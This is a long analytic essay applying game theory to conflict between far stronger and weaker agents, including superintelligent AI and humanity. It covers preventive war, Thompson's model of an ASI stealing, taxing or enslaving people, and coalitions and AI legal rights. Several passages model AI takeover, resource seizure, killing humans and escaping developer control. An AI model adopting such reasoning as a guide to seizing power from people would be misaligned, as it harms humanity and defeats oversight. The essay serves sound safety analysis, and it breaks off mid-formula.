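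The rising side may gain from a limit on its own growth. In the example with a single jump, B has no reason to attack if A's chance of winning stops at about 83 per cent. A could then expect 600 in total, rather than the 400 it would get from the war that its unlimited rise would provoke. Fearon sees a precedent in the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. Goldstein proposes a cap on increases in AI capabilities. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest, although there currently seems to be little room for one.

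A state that feared a rival's AI might also hold back from attacking for reasons the model leaves out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme, and that the rival may have nuclear weapons. According to the paper, preventive war would become much more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

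### Whether better reasoners could avoid war

Better reasoners might find bargains that others miss. The theory is enough to identify which obstacles to cooperation intelligence could remove, but experiments are needed to determine whether better reasoners do cooperate more.

One obstacle to agreement is that the two sides may disagree about the odds of winning a war. If each side thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning $100 in a war that would cost it $20, each demands at least $60 and they cannot agree. Better forecasters who shared what they knew would reach more similar estimates, but both sides gain by exaggerating their strength. Revealing the truth can also put a side at a disadvantage. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, whereas Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Fearon explains that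 the Russians would not have believed the Japanese if they had simply announced their chances, and that revealing how they planned to win would have made winning harder.

AI also makes it harder to judge who would win a war. As Goldstein points out, a benchmark score does not translate into a chance of winning, and humans and AIs have never fought a war that either could learn from. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* observes that satellites can show the size of a rival's data centre but not the algorithms running in it. Even accurate information might alarm a state by showing how far ahead its rival was.

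Better information does not help solve the commitment problem. In the example, A and B agree about all the present and future odds, and B attacks because it knows them. Powell argues that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler. Some uncertainty remained, but Britain grew more confident that no concession it could accept would satisfy him.

To avoid that kind of war, the agents need promises that will still be binding after power shifts. Powell suggests that two evenly matched sides could draw lots for the whole prize instead of fighting. In the example, each side's expected payoff would then be 500 instead of 400. But the loser would still have its army and an even chance of winning a war, so the draw would work only if something stopped the loser from fighting. An outside enforcer could do this only if it remained strong enough to punish either side.

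AI systems might be able to bind themselves. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, describes agents that commit to a bargaining procedure and let others verify it. One agent might accept an even split from anyone whose procedure does the same, and fight anyone who insists on more. DiGiovanni suggests that AIs might develop ways to do this, such as further training that gives a system a substitute goal, and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to let others verify a commitment. With such a commitment, A could make itself unable to demand 72 once it became stronger.

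For that to reassure B, the inspection has to detect a fake commitment. The commitment also has to survive A's later changes to itself and pass to any successor A builds, and B has to know that A is not hiding another system that never made the promise. Few of these requirements depend on how well A reasons, and a cleverer A might even be better at getting around its own promise.

Binding commitments can also cause the conflict they are meant to prevent. If one agent commits to taking at least 50 per cent of a resource and the other to at least 70, neither can back down. DiGiovanni therefore does not assume that capable agents will settle on compatible demands. They may do better to commit early to a way of resolving clashes and decide the exact shares once they know more about each other.

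States face the same problem when one of them expects AI to give it a decisive advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks how the United States could credibly promise not to use such an advantage to trample its adversaries. It finds this hard if they are already confident that the United States will gain the advantage and exploit it. If they are unsure, even imperfect reassurance may keep them from becoming afraid enough to start a war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* suggests building an AI that would refuse to help its own country disempower others. Other states would have to be able to check this before the AI became so powerful that their objections no longer mattered. For similar reasons, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress accelerates.

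## When one side is far stronger

A declining side can attack early only if it still has some chance of winning. David Hume considered the case where it has none in *Of Justice*, part of his 1751 *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. He imagined rational creatures living among people but so weak in body and mind that they could never resist, or even make anyone feel their resentment. Hume thought people would be obliged, out of humanity, to treat these creatures gently, but would owe them no justice, and the creatures could not own anything. "Whatever we covet, they must instantly resign", he wrote, and only compassion would hold people back.

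Hume also thought that if people could each survive and reproduce alone, and had no dealings with one another, they would be incapable of justice and would always put themselves first. This does not follow, because the threat of retaliation can keep even two self-sufficient people at peace.

Contractarians see justice as a set of rules that all parties accept for their mutual benefit. They can draw the harsh conclusion from Hume's first example that the agreement excludes anyone who can neither help nor harm the strong. Enhancing some agents enough could put everyone else in that position.

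One reply is that Hume bases the merit of justice on its usefulness to society, not on its benefit to each member. People who value such rules for the public good could extend them to the helpless. The text only partly supports this, since Hume denies that people and the weak creatures would form a society. A better reply is that real groups are seldom as helpless as the strong suppose. Hume wrote that their superiority over Native Americans "tempted" Europeans "to imagine" themselves free of all restraints of justice, which suggests they were mistaken. He added that men in many countries denied women property, but women were commonly able to break up the men's alliance and gain a share of the rights.

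Neither reading settles what a selfish agent would do, because having no duty to spare someone is not a reason to rob them. Even creatures that cannot resist may produce less next year if someone robs them this year.

### Sanctions and rivals

Thompson models an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any person. It wants zinc to make paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. People own the zinc. Thompson works through four cases, progressively weakening the human position.

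In the first case, people can still punish theft, for example with fines or limits on the ASI's electricity and computing power. Suppose trade is worth 3 to the ASI, unpunished theft 5 and punished theft −2. The ASI trades if it expects punishment. But people will punish it only if they lose less by doing so than by putting up with the theft. If they lose 10 by accepting a theft but only 4 by recovering the zinc and punishing the ASI, the threat is credible and the ASI trades. If they would lose 12 by punishing it, the ASI steals.

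Small thefts may therefore go unpunished. Thompson compares this to societies tolerating some crime because perfect enforcement would cost too much. The comparison is less reassuring if each theft makes the ASI stronger and harder to punish the next time. Legal rights for AI systems, the subject of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, could strengthen the threat of punishment by giving those systems more to lose.

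In the second case the ASI is too strong to punish, but equally strong ASIs control the neighbouring areas. If the local one takes everything, people move part of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. A patient ASI therefore "skims", taking little enough that people stay. Thompson calls this a market for theft. This competition protects people only if the rivals do not collude and people can take what matters with them, which is possible for workers and some machines but not for a zinc deposit.

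Leeson (2007) similarly argues in *Trading with Bandits* that a boycott can restrain a strong agent that stays in one place if its victims can leave. A boycott does not work when the strong can travel and the weak cannot, because raiders can keep coming back to people who refuse to deal with them.

### Bandits who settle down

Thompson's third case removes the rivals, so people have nowhere else to go. It draws on *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993), which describes Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his subjects heavily but also used his army to suppress bandits. Most of his subjects seem to have preferred him to the bandits, although he robbed them continuously while the bandits soon left.

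Olson explained this by distinguishing roving bandits from stationary ones. Roving bandits take everything, because whatever they leave will go to the next bandit. A stationary bandit who keeps other thieves out can take a share every year, and so gains by leaving people enough to make production worthwhile. Olson called this stake in the whole society's output an "encompassing interest", and compared such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters cattle rather than to a wolf. A ruler who collects half of any extra income will pay for roads or policing as long as each extra dollar spent raises total income by at least two dollars.

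The same interest leads the ruler to raise the tax until a further rise would reduce its revenue. Suppose that people would produce 200 in each period without tax, and that output falls by 2 for each percentage point of tax. The ruler then gets the most from a tax of 50 per cent, at which people produce 100 and it takes 50. At 40 or 60 per cent it would get 48.

The ruler could instead seize the whole 100. People would then have little reason to work, and it could take only 20 in each later period. In Thompson's model, let *S* be the proceeds of the first theft, *s* the proceeds of theft in each later period and *T* the tax. The strong side taxes if

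δ ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*) = (100 − 50) / (100 − 20) = 0.625.

Taxing is worth more than theft if δ is 0.9 (500 against 280), but less if δ is 0.5 (100 against 120). The condition for skimming is the same, except that *s* is what the ASI can still take after some people have left.

Thompson expects an ASI to be patient because software has no natural lifespan. He warns that it could be a mistake to design AIs that care only about the near future, which some researchers have suggested as a way to make them less inclined to seek power. If such an AI became powerful anyway, it would be more likely to take everything at once.

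But an agent that can live forever may still expect to lose control soon. Olson argues that autocrats who expect a short reign confiscate property that is worth more than the tax it would yield during that reign. Suppose an ASI with a δ of 0.9 has a 40 per cent chance each period of losing its position to a newer system. Its effective patience is then 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which is low enough that it steals.

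Real rulers may also want things other than revenue. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) questions whether they maximise profit, citing Stalin and Mao, who both presided over famines that killed millions of the people whose work supported their states. Olson acknowledges that autocrats spend heavily on armies, prestige and conquest, but treats these as uses for the surplus, not as reasons to destroy its source.

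Even a perfectly rational ruler offers limited protection. In the example, people keep 50 of the 200 they could have produced. They might do better if the ruler could bind itself to a lower tax, and Thompson thinks an ASI might do so if this encouraged enough extra production. By the same reasoning, he says, an ASI that enslaved people would provide food, health care and education whenever these increased what it could extract. Such an ASI would have a reason to avoid pointless cruelty, but not to support anyone too old or ill to work.

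### Payment for goods that do not exist yet

In Thompson's last case, the ASI has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many other ASIs are competing for the same zinc, so it has no future taxes to protect. People can still decide how much to produce before the ASI arrives.

Suppose the ASI gets 100 from stealing a full store of zinc, 60 from buying it, 40 from leaving people alone and working elsewhere, and 5 from stealing the little that people keep for their own use. It steals if people fill their stores, but leaves them alone if they produce only for themselves. It can also pay in advance and collect the zinc once people have produced it. Because it has to wait, this is worth 60δ, so it pays in advance if δ is at least 40/60, or about 0.67. If it is less patient, it leaves people alone and they live at subsistence level. People who have been paid keep their promise, because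 otherwise the ASI would come back and take what they had.

Thompson describes humanity as worse off in each successive case, but by his own payoffs the last case is not always the worst. People who are paid in advance in that case do as well as people who can punish theft, and better than people who pay tax.

The idea comes from Leeson's study of west central Africa in the second half of the nineteenth century. Villages in the interior produced ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. Caravans of middlemen, typically 70 or 80 people, collected these goods for European exporters on the coast. The middlemen were the villages' only source of guns and rarely supplied any. They could fetch reinforcements from the coast or escape there with what they stole, while the villagers rarely travelled far.

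According to Leeson, the villagers protected themselves by taking payment first and producing the goods later. A caravan could not steal rubber that nobody had yet collected, and it stood to lose its advance if it killed the people who owed it. Villagers also protected themselves by demanding tribute from travelling traders, which Leeson interprets as compensation for the risk of dealing with them. *Efficient Plunder* argues more generally that robbers and victims both gain by reducing the waste that violent theft causes, and that this limits how destructive such theft can become.

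Leeson's evidence comes from about 20 European travellers, many of them traders. It shows that parties of very unequal strength could trade, but not that the weaker ones were safe. One of the travellers, the explorer Verney Lovett Cameron, reported that caravans robbed people in places where they had no guns, and that some leaders let their men loot the country for food and slaves. Withholding production does not protect people from a raider who wants to enslave them, nor does it protect anything else that already exists, such as land, minerals or sunlight.

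### If the strong side can use the resources itself

In his tax case, Thompson assumes the weak side's future output is worth having. He defends this with comparative advantage, arguing that an ASI has better uses for its computing power than producing zinc, so it gains by leaving that work to people. The size of the gain depends on how many resources the ASI would need to replace them.

To extend Thompson's model, suppose the strong side seizes the weak side's resources and puts its own machines to work on them. As before, it gets 100 at once. The machines then produce 100 in each later period, as much as people produced under the tax. In each of those periods, the strong side earns 100 minus the cost of running the machines, instead of the 20 it could steal. The tax still yields 50.

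| Cost of running the machines, per period | What the strong side earns after seizure, per period | Patience needed for it to tax instead |
|---|---|---|
| **80** | 20 | 0.625 |
| **65** | 35 | 0.77 |
| **55** | 45 | 0.91 |
| **50** | 50 | No amount is enough |
| **20** | 80 | No amount is enough |

If the strong side can earn as much from seized resources as it would collect in tax, no amount of patience protects the weak side. If it can earn more, patience makes seizure more attractive. With running costs of 20 and a δ of 0.9, taxing is worth 500 and seizure 820, and the gap widens as δ rises. This can happen even when the strong side uses the resources no better than their owners do, as long as it earns more from them than the owners would pay in tax.

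The same mechanism underlies the forecast that AGI will make conquest profitable. At present an invader would find it hard to replace the people who do most of the work, as in the top row of the table. As machines take over that work, this becomes less of an obstacle and value shifts from people to resources. Under the forecast, political instability begins well before machines can do everything, as automation upsets the balance of trade between countries.

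The weaker country may also have machines to defend it, so the shift does not determine who can conquer whom. But where one side is defenceless, the value of its labour matters a great deal. Olson notes that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves, because captives produced too little beyond their own needs to make guarding them worthwhile. This low productivity protected hunter-gatherers from slavery but would not have deterred neighbours who wanted their hunting grounds.

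### A little sunlight

A strong side that took most of the resources could still leave people enough to live on. Some supporters of faster AI development argue that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system has so many other resources.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that a small loss is still a loss. If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Arnault would hardly miss the money, but that alone gives him no reason to send it to a stranger.

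People might offer to work in exchange for sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to selling Arnault a single biscuit for $77. Arnault might want the biscuit, but he won't pay $77 if he can get one more cheaply elsewhere. Similarly, people could earn their sunlight only if they used it to make something worth more to the superintelligence than what it could make with the same light. This is the comparison in the table, with sunlight as the resource. Comparative advantage does not guarantee that people would meet this condition. Even if they could make better use of the light, a superintelligence could probably force them to do so without paying them, like the conquering dictator in *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*.

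Yudkowsky's argument requires an agent that always wants more. Hume observed that people don't bother to divide up water or air when there is plenty for everyone, and an agent with modest wants might treat sunlight the same way. Yudkowsky doubts that companies would stop after building such an agent. If an AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would consider it a failure and build another. The search for AIs that solve harder problems also favours those that pursue their goals persistently.

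Several commenters on Yudkowsky's post object that a superintelligence might care about people a little. One points out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, so anyone who expected some generosity from him would have been right. Yudkowsky replies that rich people give to causes they choose, and that an AI would have to want people to survive. He agrees that an AI that did want this would need only a small share of its resources to keep them alive. At 100 watts each, eight billion human bodies need 800 gigawatts, which is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, although growing their food takes much more.

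Another commenter distinguishes caring a little from caring enough. An AI that would give up at most a dollar's worth of resources to save someone will not save them if more is needed, and far more would be needed if other AIs were taking Earth apart for materials. The solar system is so large that kindness would require a smaller sacrifice, but as with Hume's weak creatures, the weak side still depends on the strong side's compassion.

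### Indifference and unreliable helpers

A self-sufficient ASI with little reason to steal might still do great harm by accident, such as through pollution. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to stop if both sides could define and enforce the agreement cheaply. People would be willing to offer more to stop greater harm.

People would have difficulty finding something to offer a far stronger agent. Even a self-sufficient agent may want more energy or land. People could offer those resources in exchange for cooperation, but the agent would also have a reason to seize those resources. If it wants nothing that people have, it has no reason to rob them, but they also have nothing to offer it. Offers work best when people control something the agent wants but cannot easily seize, such as information or future work.

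Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, offers a different reason for restraint. Gans starts from a "jungle" economy, in which a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips begins with no power but can spend resources to gain it. If each increase in power brings in more resources than the AI spent on it, the AI keeps going until it owns everything.

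Gans then assumes that an AI can improve only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires one that specialises in power. The paperclip AI now has the same problem as the people who built it. If it switches on an AI that seeks power, the new AI will become stronger than it and take its resources, so no paperclips will get made. It therefore switches on only research AIs, which cannot seize anything, and gets its materials through trade. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, likewise argues that classic arguments about AI risk overstate an AI's reason to improve itself.

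The argument is valid, but it rests on strong assumptions. Gans acknowledges that it fails if an AI can improve itself directly while keeping its goals, or can give another AI goals that reliably match its own. Thompson simply assumes that an ASI is strong enough to control its helpers. Yudkowsky thinks even a lazy AI might build a hard-working successor to save itself effort. In VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem*, Gans warns that the greater danger may be a person who deliberately builds an AI to acquire power.

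Gans supports the first assumption with Babbage's argument that specialising improves mental as well as manual work. The restraint comes from specialisation, because an AI that could master every task by itself, including seizure, would not need a helper it could not trust.

### The cost and risk of conquest

The worked extension has so far treated seizure as free and certain. Suppose instead that machines cost 40 to run, so the strong side earns 60 in each period after seizure. With a δ of 0.9, seizure is worth 640 and taxing is worth 500, so seizure would not be worthwhile if it cost more than 140. With a δ of 0.99, the cost would have to exceed 1,040 to deter the strong side, because it gives more weight to the extra income in later periods. The cost of a single war is therefore a weak deterrent against a very patient agent.

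Suppose that a failed attempt leaves the strong side with no income from the weak side, now or later. The attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is at least 78 per cent when δ is 0.9, or 83 per cent when δ is 0.99. Patience does not make the risk of failure less of a deterrent, because a patient agent also cares more about the taxes it would lose. A large enough gain does make it less of a deterrent. If the strong side could earn 500 in each period from the same resources, an 11 per cent chance of success would be enough when δ is 0.9.

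Matthew Barnett thinks it quite likely that AI will eventually push wages below subsistence, but he doubts that AIs would kill people for their resources. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, he argues that people would resist, that laws and norms would hinder them, and that other AIs might distrust one that had robbed and killed. Even small drawbacks can deter an attack if they outweigh the gain. The United States, for example, could easily occupy Costa Rica but has little to gain by doing so.

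Others reply that a superintelligence could kill everyone with almost no effort, for example with tiny machines that spread around the world before anyone noticed them. Barnett answers that this would still take some effort, and that the AI would gain very little from the materials in human bodies because they are so easy to find elsewhere. This is a good answer if the AI wants only those materials, but a weaker one if people occupy land or use energy that the AI could put to better use. One commenter adds that the AI could also lose resources by delaying, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant stars out of reach. Nobody has a reliable estimate of what the AI would gain or lose by killing everyone, and the outcome could depend on a small difference between the two.

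Another commenter suggests that an ASI might spare humanity to show any other superintelligence it later met that it could be trusted. Sparing people would require little of the ASI. A sceptic replies that other superintelligences might see humans as no more capable of negotiating than rocks. If so, killing them would not damage the ASI's reputation.

Costa Rica, which abolished its army in 1948, is protected partly by its low value as a conquest and partly by a treaty that commits other countries in the Americas to help defend it. An invader would have to consider how those countries might respond.

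## How coalitions and enforceable property sustain exchange

A treaty like Costa Rica's works only if the other members would honour it. In *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, Piccione and Rubinstein (2007) modelled a world with no such alliances. Agents are strictly ranked by strength, and everyone knows the ranking. A stronger agent can take anything a weaker one holds without loss to itself. The jungle is in equilibrium when no agent would gain by taking from anyone weaker. The strongest agent gets the goods it likes best, the second strongest gets what it likes best from the rest, and so on down the ranking.

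Weaker agents get something only because each stronger agent can consume a limited amount. If there are 100 units of food and five agents who can each eat 30, the three strongest get 30 each, the fourth gets 10 and the fifth gets nothing. An agent that becomes ten times stronger gains nothing unless it moves up the order of strength. A bigger appetite can matter more than greater strength. If the strongest agent could eat 60 units, the second would still get 30, but the third would get 10 and the last two nothing.

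Piccione and Rubinstein accept that without this limit the strongest agent would take everything. They justify the limit on the grounds that people can physically consume only so much, and they leave out the desire for wealth as a source of status or influence. This justification does not apply to an AI that can always find a use for more energy.

The outcome is efficient in the economist's sense that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse, even though the fifth agent can starve. Rubinstein partly wanted to unsettle economists who praise markets as efficient in this sense. In one of the paper's examples, a chief owns all the houses and wants only gold, while merchants with different amounts of gold each want a house. The richest merchant chooses first, as the strongest agent would in the jungle.

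The goods in the basic model already exist, so the strong, unlike Olson's stationary bandit, don't have to worry that people will stop working. An extension adds production, but it lets a strong agent rearrange other agents' work and does not model their incentive to make an effort. Piccione adds that the strongest agent may use up materials that a weaker one needs, even when other materials would have suited the strongest agent equally well.

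Even a dominant agent may want to trade once it has taken all it can by force. In *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box*, Houba and Luttens (2025) assume that the stronger of two agents can seize some goods but not others. After the seizure, both agents can usually still gain by swapping. The stronger agent therefore uses seizure partly as a threat, to get better terms in the trade that follows. The weaker agent's outcome depends on how much it can keep out of the stronger agent's reach.

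### How large a coalition has to be

Piccione and Rubinstein's agents cannot join forces. The following example extends the contest between two agents to allow it. Suppose a strong agent has 40 units of fighting strength and each of its neighbours has 10. A successful raid on one neighbour's store would bring in 30, but the raider would lose 15 through damage and lost trade whether or not it succeeded. With *m* = 1, the raider beats a lone neighbour 80 per cent of the time, so it expects to take 24, a net gain of 9. If five neighbours defend the store together, its chance of success falls to 44 per cent and it expects to take only 13, less than the 15 it would lose.

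Let *S* be the raider's strength, *d* the strength of each defender, *V* the value of the store and *c* the cost of the raid. A raid does not pay if the number of defenders, *n*, satisfies

*n* > (*S*/*d*) × ((*V* − *c*)/*c*)¹ᐟᵐ.

In the example, this means more than four defenders. A raider ten times as strong would require more than 40, so the coalition has to grow in proportion to the strength of the agent it faces. An agent stronger than everyone else combined may be too strong for any coalition. A more valuable store also needs more defenders. If it is worth 60 instead of 30, it needs thirteen when *m* is 1 but only six when *m* is 3, because decisive weapons favour whichever side is ahead.

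### Why allies may not turn up

The calculation assumes that every member fights. Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain why members might not, using a model in which identical agents form groups to compete for a prize. Each member contributes its own resources but shares the benefit with the rest of the group, so it has a reason to leave the fighting to others. The winners may then fight each other over the prize. If *n* winners fight over a prize worth *R*, each gets *R*/*n* but spends so much on this second contest that it is left with only *R*/*n*².

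The table applies the model to six agents and a prize worth 360.

| Groups | Expected gain per agent if winners fight over the prize | Expected gain per agent if winners share it equally |
|---|---|---|
| **Six agents alone** | 10 | 10 |
| **Three pairs** | 20 | 40 |
| **Two groups of three** | 16.7 | 50 |
| **One group of six** | 10 | 60 |

Pairs do better than lone agents because each member relies on its partner, so everyone arms less. But if members of the winning group fight each other over the prize, larger groups lose this advantage, and a group of six does no better than six separate agents. With a binding agreement to share equally, the largest group does best. Secure property within a coalition can therefore matter more than the coalition's size.

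Without such an agreement, coalitions are fragile. Suppose one of the three pairs splits up. Its two former members each fight for the whole prize, while a member of either remaining pair would be left with only 90 even after winning. Competing is no longer worthwhile for the two pairs, so the agents that split up expect 90 each instead of 20. The other pairs then have the same reason to split, and once all six agents are alone, each expects only 10. A coalition can survive the temptation to split if its members foresee this whole sequence, a condition that game theorists call farsighted stability.

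With three agents, no grouping is stable unless allies fight better together than separately. If all three compete alone for a prize of 360, each expects 40. If two of them ally and agree to split any winnings equally, they reduce their efforts so much that they still expect only 40 each, while the outsider expects 160.

### When the strongest agent can buy allies

A strong agent may not need to defeat a coalition if it can bribe some of its members. In another example, the strong agent can defeat any four neighbours but not five, each neighbour has a store worth 30, and a war costs the strong agent 40. If one of the five neighbours agrees to stand aside, the strong agent takes 120 from the other four and has 80 left after the war to pay for the bribe. That neighbour might accept very little, since it expects to keep its own store whether or not it takes the bribe.

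Trade within the coalition makes its members more expensive to bribe. If each member earns 25 by dealing with the others and would lose this by standing aside, the bribe has to exceed 25. The strong agent can still afford one such bribe, but in a coalition of eight it would have to bribe four members, paying more than 100 in total to make 80 by robbing the rest. Exchange among the weak therefore helps to protect them from the strong agent, even if that agent buys nothing from them.

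Whether a member accepts a bribe depends as much on what it expects to happen as on what it is offered. A member that expects the coalition to collapse also expects to lose its trade, so it may accept almost anything to save its own store. But members who think further ahead are harder to bribe, because they see that once the others have lost, nobody will be left to help them if the strong agent breaks its promise to spare them.

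*Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict* (Smith, Skarbek and Wilson, 2009) tested whether people form protective coalitions. The philosopher Robert Nozick had argued that people without a government would join protective associations, and that one association would eventually dominate. In the experiment, six players each received between 19 and 29 units, which they could use to earn money, attack or defend. An attack's chance of success equalled the attacker's share of all the units the two sides committed. In half of the 12 sessions, players could form groups that pooled their defences.

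On average, players kept 27.7 per cent of their units earning money when they could form groups and 35.1 per cent when they could not, a statistically insignificant difference. An average player who earned all the time and never lost a unit would have made about $44, but actual earnings averaged $14.50. In one session, all six players joined the same group and went on robbing each other. In another, five players formed a group, pooled their defences and held off the only player outside it, but earlier raids had already done most of the damage.

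Four sessions reached full cooperation, two with groups and two without. In all four, players used the chat to agree on a truce. Similar proposals failed in several other sessions, in one case because a single player would not commit. The experiment suggests that a shared defence does little good unless the members also agree not to rob each other.

### What enforcement saves and what it costs

An authority that protects property makes seizure less rewarding and leaves agents with less to guard. Skaperdas and Vaidya model this with two groups that contest part of a country's land. Each group spends a quarter of the value of the insecure land on arms, as do two countries that dispute land and trade on a world market. With 200 units of land, each worth one unit of labour, a group puts 50 units of labour into arms when no land is secure, 25 when half of it is, and 5 when nine-tenths of it is.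 Securing nine-tenths of the land therefore frees 90 units of labour across the two groups, which is a net gain if courts and police use less than that.

However, small improvements in enforcing property rights could make people worse off. Garfinkel and Skaperdas cite a model by Francisco Gonzalez in which people are worse off with moderately secure property than with either very secure or very insecure property.

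Owners can also pay others not to steal. Skaperdas and Vaidya describe models by Herschel Grossman in which property owners do better by giving up some land, or by paying a tax that raises workers' wages, than by defending everything they have. When wages are higher, workers lose more income by spending time on theft. This only works if others have productive work to give up, so it would not restrain an agent that earns far more by seizing property than by working.

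Skaperdas and Vaidya collect estimates of what conflict costs and compare them with the losses from taxes and trade barriers, which economists study more often.

| Source of cost | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| **Military spending worldwide, 2023** | 2.3% of GDP |
| **Conflict of all kinds, average country over about 30 years** | 8% of consumption |
| **Growth of the mafia in two regions of southern Italy** | 16% of GDP per person |
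| **Civil war, over ten years** | 20% of GDP |
| **Distortions caused by taxes** | 0.5% to 2.5% of GDP |
| **Distortions caused by trade restrictions** | 0.01% to 0.2% of GDP |

Policing and prisons add to these costs. California budgeted $14.75 billion for prisons and rehabilitation in 2023–24, about 65 per cent of what it spent on higher education. These figures come from different methods, so they can't be added together. Military spending is also hard to classify, because forces that protect one country can threaten another. Still, the figures suggest that a country can lose several times as much when property becomes insecure as it normally spends on its army.

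### Theft and trade in the laboratory

In *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, Duffy and Kim (2003) measured what an authority can add. Ten players decided in each of 30 rounds whether to be producers or predators. Producers also chose how much of their time to spend on defence. Given the payoffs, selfish players should settle on seven predators and three producers, with the producers spending 70 per cent of their time on defence. Predators would then earn $0.60 a round and producers $0.41.

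In a second version, an eleventh player acted as the government and set the level of defence for all producers before the others chose their roles. This player earned the same as a producer. If the government sets defence at 80 per cent, predators earn less than producers, so everyone should produce and earn $1.20.

| Average over the last ten rounds | Without a government | With a government |
|---|---|---|
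| **Time producers spent on defence** | 56% | 79% |
| **Predators among the ten players** | Slightly more than 7 | 0.6 |

Duffy and Kim ran three sessions of each version. Without a government, producers tended to spend too little on defence, which attracted more predators. In one session, everyone became a predator in two of the 30 rounds, so nobody produced anything. A producer acting alone takes the number of predators as given, but a government that moves first can allow for the fact that more defence will discourage people from becoming predators.

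This protection used up four-fifths of the $6 a round that each player could have earned if everyone had produced and nobody had needed any defence. All three players who acted as the government tried cutting defence to 70 per cent in some rounds, hoping the others would keep producing, but with little success. The experiment also gave the government the same interests as the producers and made its decisions irreversible, whereas real rulers may keep the proceeds for themselves or break their word.

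Duffy and Kim's players could not trade, but those in *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property* (Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson, 2010) could specialise, exchange goods and steal from each other at no cost. Only some groups came to respect property without outside enforcement. This happened when players organised themselves, understood what they could gain from trade, persuaded each other that avoiding theft benefited everyone, and showed by their actions that they meant to cooperate. Giving individuals ways to protect their own goods made results worse on average.

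A follow-up, *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade* (Kimbrough, 2010), found that players in five out of six sessions invented a convention of "mutual taking", which turned the ability to steal into a means of exchange. Trade then crowded out theft. Kimbrough had tried to predict the players' behaviour with software agents that followed simple rules, such as returning favours. The agents did not produce the convention themselves, but they adopted it once Kimbrough made it available, and then behaved much as people had.

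Many players also moved from theft to exchange in *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange* (Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues, 2018). They began by trying to take resources, which the owners could resist at a loss to both sides. Over time, they shifted to giving voluntarily and receiving in return. They had good reason to do so, because their supplies ran short at different times.

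Past experience affects how easily this happens. In *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson put players in three separate villages that could import one good only from far away. Players with a history of unenforced property found it harder to specialise and trade over long distances. Campos-Ortiz and Putterman found that people from countries with more trust stole less at first and produced more. They also found that people from countries with better political institutions were more willing to pay taxes to protect property.

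These experiments show that people can sometimes establish property without a state. But the players had similar abilities, and nobody was strong enough to ignore what the others might do in return.

### Contract and property rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* applies the case for enforceable property to AI systems whose goals conflict with human goals. They would give AIs the legal rights that corporations already have to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as a way out of the prisoner's dilemma between humans and AIs. They think a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one many animals have, would do little to prevent conflict.

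Contract rights can make possible trades that would otherwise fail. Suppose an AI can do a job that is worth 10 to a client and costs the AI 4, and the client promises to pay 7 afterwards. If the AI cannot sue, the client can keep the work and pay nothing. An AI that expects this refuses the job, and neither side gains. If a court can make the client pay, the AI can take the job and each side gains 3. The AI also needs to own the 7, since otherwise its developer could take the payment. A right to sue for damage similarly helps protect its equipment.

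One such job would not outweigh the gains from a successful attack, but a long series of jobs might. With the same payoffs as the trader in the earlier example (3 from peace, 5 from an attack and 1 in each period after it), an agent keeps the peace if δ is at least 0.5. If trade raises the value of peace from 3 to 4, a δ of 0.25 is enough. Rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it, because mutual attack can still be an equilibrium.

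Rights have this effect only while someone can enforce them. If an AI gains 3 from honest dealing and 5 from theft, and the fine for theft is 6, honesty is the better choice only if the chance of having to pay the fine is more than one in three. An AI that becomes better at hiding theft or resisting the court can push the chance below that level even if the law doesn't change. For Salib and Goldstein's "high-power" systems, which could reliably overpower humanity, the chance would be below that level from the start.

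AIs would have the opposite worry, because they would depend on human courts to rule against humans, and on human legislatures not to repeal their rights once the AIs had done the work. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a similar problem in any agreement to disarm, since weapons are the ultimate means of enforcing agreements. A ruler with a monopoly of force can stop subjects from fighting each other, but nobody can stop the ruler from taking their property. Modern states have partly solved this by dividing power among courts, legislatures, officials and voters, so that anyone who uses force unlawfully faces opposition from many sides.

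A legal system that included many AIs with different goals might gain the same kind of protection. An AI with property to lose would have a reason to help stop another AI that stole, much as trade within a coalition makes its members harder to bribe. Copies with the same goals would not check each other in this way. Property rights would also let AIs buy chips and energy they could later use in a war, which might make conflict more likely if their chance of winning grew faster than the value of trade.

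A very capable agent might also use the law itself to take property. Skaperdas and Vaidya treat a lawsuit as a contest in which each side spends resources on evidence and arguments. If the court starts without bias, the rightful owner's chance of winning is

ψ*a*ᵐ / (ψ*a*ᵐ + (1 − ψ)*b*ᵐ).

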